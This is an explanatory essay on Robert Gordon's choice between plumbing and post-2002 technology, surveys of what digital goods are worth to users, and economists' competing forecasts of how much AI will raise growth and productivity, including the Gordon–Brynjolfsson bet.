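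Gordon joked about asking a roomful of 15-year-olds, and survey answers did differ by age. About 38 percent of Generation Z and millennials would rather lose their heating for a week in the colder months than lose the Internet, compared with just under 24 percent of baby boomers.

An older British poll shows how loosely people answer such questions. *Would you give up baths forever to stay online?* describes a poll of 2,000 people by the comparison site Cable.co.uk, in which 14 percent said they would give up mains water before the Internet. The question is close to Gordon's Minneapolis question, and the result heavily favors him. But 34 percent of the same people said they would happily cut off a finger to stay online.

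In 2011 the Science Museum in London asked 3,000 adults what they could not live without, to promote an exhibition about water. Time covered the results under the headline *Facebook More Important than Toilets that Flush, Say British*. GMA Network published the full ranking, in which Facebook came fifth and a flushing toilet ninth. An Internet connection came second, ahead of clean drinking water, so the respondents almost certainly didn't take "live without" literally. The 2017 survey is better evidence because it made people weigh one loss directly against others, and toilets easily beat Facebook in it.

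### What are the newer goods worth?

A later study used real money on a much larger scale. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. They offered each user between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month and warned that they might hold them to their answer. They paid 113 people a total of about $14,400. The median user wanted $31, and national medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

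The researchers also had many of the same users rank ten digital goods, including Facebook, by best-worst scaling, and then used Facebook's dollar value to estimate the value of the other nine. The ten goods were worth $2.52 trillion a year to Facebook users in the 13 countries, or about 6 percent of those countries' combined GDP. Only the Facebook figure is based on enforceable offers. Four of the eight authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The researchers warn that some of the value people put on these goods may reflect addiction.

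Eight of the ten goods, including YouTube, Google Maps and WhatsApp, appeared after 2002 and so belong to Option B. The other two, Amazon and the top-ranked Google Search, are available under Option A. The American share of the total is $1.29 trillion, or roughly $10,000 per household. That is a large sum for goods that are mostly free, and much more than the 2017 survey implied. It is still below the $20,000 pay cut that respondents in 2017 preferred to a year without toilets, though the two studies' methods differ so much that the comparison is very rough.

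The results for poorer countries give Kelly some support. For each additional $10,000 of GDP per person, the value of the ten goods relative to GDP per person was about two percentage points lower, so these goods matter more relative to income in poorer countries. However, the sample included no low-income countries, and toilets were not on the list. The authors suggest that future surveys add goods such as cleaner water, which would bring the surveys closer to Gordon's question.

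## What can the choice say about growth from AI?

Gordon's 2012 version of the choice ended with the iPad. He has since judged AI by much the same standard. In his 2018 paper, he called the impact of robots and AI "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", because they were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries. The paper appeared more than four years before ChatGPT popularized generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request.

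Gordon did not change his mind after ChatGPT came out. "It's not going to be a revolution," he says in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expects AI to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers did, for two reasons. The first is that smartphones and apps "really are minor" next to having trucks instead of horses. This repeats the toilet choice with a different old invention, and it concerns the past twenty years, not AI. The second is that AI can automate too small a share of work to matter much to the whole economy. The second argument is better because it can be checked against what AI does.

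Kevin Kelly predicted in his 2013 essay that AI would prove Gordon wrong. He imagined economics students in 2095 explaining that Gordon had missed "cheap AI", big data and personal robots, although early forms of all three were visible when Gordon wrote. Kelly was right that cheap AI was coming, but whether it matters as much for growth as he thought is still in dispute.

### The choice with AI in it

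The choice can be updated for AI. In Option A, people keep running water, indoor toilets and the technology of 2021, but use no generative AI. In Option B, they keep generative AI but have no indoor toilets and carry their water in from outside. Most people would presumably still keep the toilet. In the 2017 survey, about 72 percent of Americans would have kept their toilets over the whole Internet, and generative AI is only one of its current uses.

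To learn about growth from the answer to Gordon's question, a reader has to separate what AI can do, what it is worth to its users, and what it adds to measured output.

By late 2026, AI writes much of the software at leading AI companies and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. But they doubt that AI will soon bring explosive growth, because they question how much of this will reach GDP. A proof about fluid flow, for example, adds almost nothing to GDP in the year someone finds it.

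Generative AI's value to users is smaller than its capabilities might suggest. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who both worked on the 2023 Facebook study, estimated that it gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, or roughly $700 per household. That is about a thirteenth of what the 2023 study found for its ten digital goods. The figure must be higher now, since the systems are much better and more people use them. But the 2024 estimate would have to grow nearly thirtyfold to reach $20,000 per household, the pay cut that respondents in 2017 preferred to a year without toilets.

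People will probably keep choosing the toilet for some time, but their choice does not limit how much AI can add to growth. In a made-up example, a household with an income of $80,000 values its own use of AI at $1,000 a year and its plumbing at $12,000. Meanwhile, companies use AI to design products, run warehouses and test materials, which adds three percentage points a year to growth. After 15 years, the extra growth has raised output by 56 percent. If the household's income rises in proportion, it is about $45,000 higher than it would have been. The household would still give up its own chatbot before its toilet, and rightly so, because losing the chatbot would not reduce its income.

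If the whole society had to give up AI, the household would lose the $45,000, so a well-informed household should keep the AI. But few people could know how much of their income came from software in other people's offices, and most of the growth that optimists expect from AI has not happened yet.

### Can AI get around "only once"?

Gordon claims that the greatest gains, like those from plumbing, could happen only once. AI that does research seems to weaken this claim, because it might produce a steady supply of new inventions.

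In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, with technologies whose effect lasts longer. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions and new ways of organizing factories, and the microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

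In this scheme, plumbing is a gain that happens only once, like the light bulb, and so would be each invention that AI made. But growth over a century is made up of many such gains, and it depends on how often they arrive and how large they are relative to the economy. Gordon also has to assume that people will not find big new ones quickly enough, and AI is directly relevant to that assumption. He lists "the declining productivity of research workers" among the causes of slow growth. If AI can do much of those workers' job, it could weaken that explanation.

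How much AI could raise growth depends on the parts of research that it cannot speed up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones calls these "weak links". A desktop computer, he writes, has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do the rest of the work. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the drug would arrive in seven years instead of ten, and a company working on one drug at a time would finish only 43 percent more drugs over the same period. Progress in mathematics has been faster, partly because a computer can check a proof in minutes.

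Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, which has averaged about 2 percent a year in the United States for 150 years. But Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports his illustrative calculation that replacing all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

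### Forecasts from 0.05 points to 30 percent

The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by about 0.55 percent over the next decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. That is the total for all ten years, or about 0.05 points a year. Acemoglu's method, from a 2024 paper, is a short multiplication:

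Productivity gain = share of work that AI takes over × average cost saving on that work

He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the economy, and that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of all work. Cutting the cost of this work by around 15 percent gives a gain of about 0.7 percent. He lowered that figure because some of the tasks are harder for AI to learn.

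The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other researchers' estimates into the same formula and got a middle figure of 0.68 points *a year*, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Over a decade that is more than ten times Acemoglu's total. The gap is large because the formula multiplies its inputs. Doubling the share of work that AI can affect, the share of it that is profitable to automate and the cost saving makes the answer eight times as large, even if none of the three assumptions looks extreme on its own.

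Acemoglu's inputs now look low, because his 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, not of systems that write text and code, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. The formula also covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out any effect of faster research. But it shows how AI can make a large difference in one job and still have little effect on the whole economy. Brynjolfsson found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of some customer service agents by as much as 34 percent, according to Marketplace. If jobs like theirs produced 2 percent of output, the same gain in all of them would raise total output by only about 0.7 percent.

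Other mainstream forecasts fall between Acemoglu's and about 1.5 points a year. Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts for 2025–35, including an extra 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD and just under 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. The Goldman Sachs figure applies to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, doubted in May 2026 that AI would match even the computer boom of 1996–2004.

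Some people who run AI companies, or have worked at them, expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying it could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and found that the median person in every group expected growth of about 2.5 percent.

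Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. The table follows their advice. It assumes that each rate lasts for the whole period, though the people quoted did not necessarily claim this.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent American average | 2% | 1.3 |
| Median in the survey of five groups | 2.5% | 1.4 |
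| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4.2–8.1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 |

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Even that baseline would astonish Gordon, since the American economy grew by less than 4 percent a year in its best half-century, from 1920 to 1970.

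They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. Normally, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, this limit disappears. An economy can then use its output to build more machines, which produce more output, and so on. A standard textbook model will produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers.

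But they argue that five things must all hold for it to happen soon:

1. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
2. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever becomes automated.
3. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
4. AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
5. AI has to automate research and make technology advance explosively.

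The second condition is the least obvious. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people will spend less of their income on it and more on things that still need human labor or scarce materials. Those things then make up most of the economy and limit its growth. Moll and Imas mention "messy jobs" and services in which people value the human contact. Repairing a toilet is probably a good example of a messy job.

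The two economists have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. This bet is much safer than their stated view, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent. Growth that high would make Amodei right and their baseline far too low.

Anthropic's own economic research does not settle on Amodei's figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030, which differ in how quickly AI takes over cognitive work. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and in the extreme one, growth reaches about 15 percent a year. Jones worked on both this paper and the 19 percent calculation, so the spread comes more from assumptions about AI's progress than from rival schools of economics.

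### The bet and the productivity figures

Gordon has backed his view with a $400 bet against Brynjolfsson on the website Long Bets. Andrew McAfee, a colleague of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if labor productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon argued that the average for the 2010s had been only 1.1 percent, so growth would have to speed up by more than 60 percent. Syverson (2026), using newer data, puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, which makes the target look less ambitious.

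Brynjolfsson is well ahead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on November 5, nonfarm business productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, puts the average since 2019 at 2.1 percent.

For Gordon to win the bet, productivity would now have to grow by less than about 1 percent a year until the end of 2029. If growth returned to the 1.1 percent he cited for the 2010s, Brynjolfsson would still win narrowly. Revisions to the data could still change this, but 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Long Bets series* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance, which looks too low.

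But the terms of the bet do not mention AI, and some of the growth had other causes. Productivity surged in late 2020 and early 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. AEI's *Unhappy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation* describes a paper in which Gordon and Hassan Sayed attribute that surge entirely to businesses whose employees could work remotely. This explanation is plausible but slightly awkward for Gordon, because working from home on that scale relied on fast home broadband and video calls, which few households had in 2002. Some of the technology he had dismissed as new ways to consume therefore helped people work.

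The yearly figures since then do not follow the spread of AI either. Productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025, and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew fastest in 2024, yet in March 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6 percent of American companies were using AI, and its economist Joseph Briggs called the effect on the whole economy "quite negligible". Growth then slowed as more companies adopted AI. A few years of noisy data cannot rule out a contribution from AI, but they give no reason to credit it with the acceleration.

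Brynjolfsson explains the delay with what he calls the J-curve, in which companies first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology, which can lower measured productivity, and the gains come later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told Marketplace that its contract-reviewing AI still needed supervision, like a new employee who slows everyone down at first. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was moving from this investment phase into a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, though the official figure is now 2.3 percent.

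The J-curve is a reasonable account of how electricity spread, but it is hard to test in its early phase, because weak growth and strong growth both fit it. McAfee reports a different view, held by the economist Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve idea. Rock thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too recent to appear. If he is right, AI has helped Brynjolfsson, but the systems that prompted most of the forecasts above have not yet contributed much.

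The 2.2 percent average since 2019 equals the average since 1947, so the acceleration has so far returned American productivity growth to its postwar norm after a slow decade. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year is still a large improvement, and Gordon did not expect it. If AI had caused all of it, Acemoglu's forecast would already be far too low.

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. CSIS considers the evidence too weak to justify the adjustment, and warns that the expected gains are hiding the cost of restrictions on trade and immigration.
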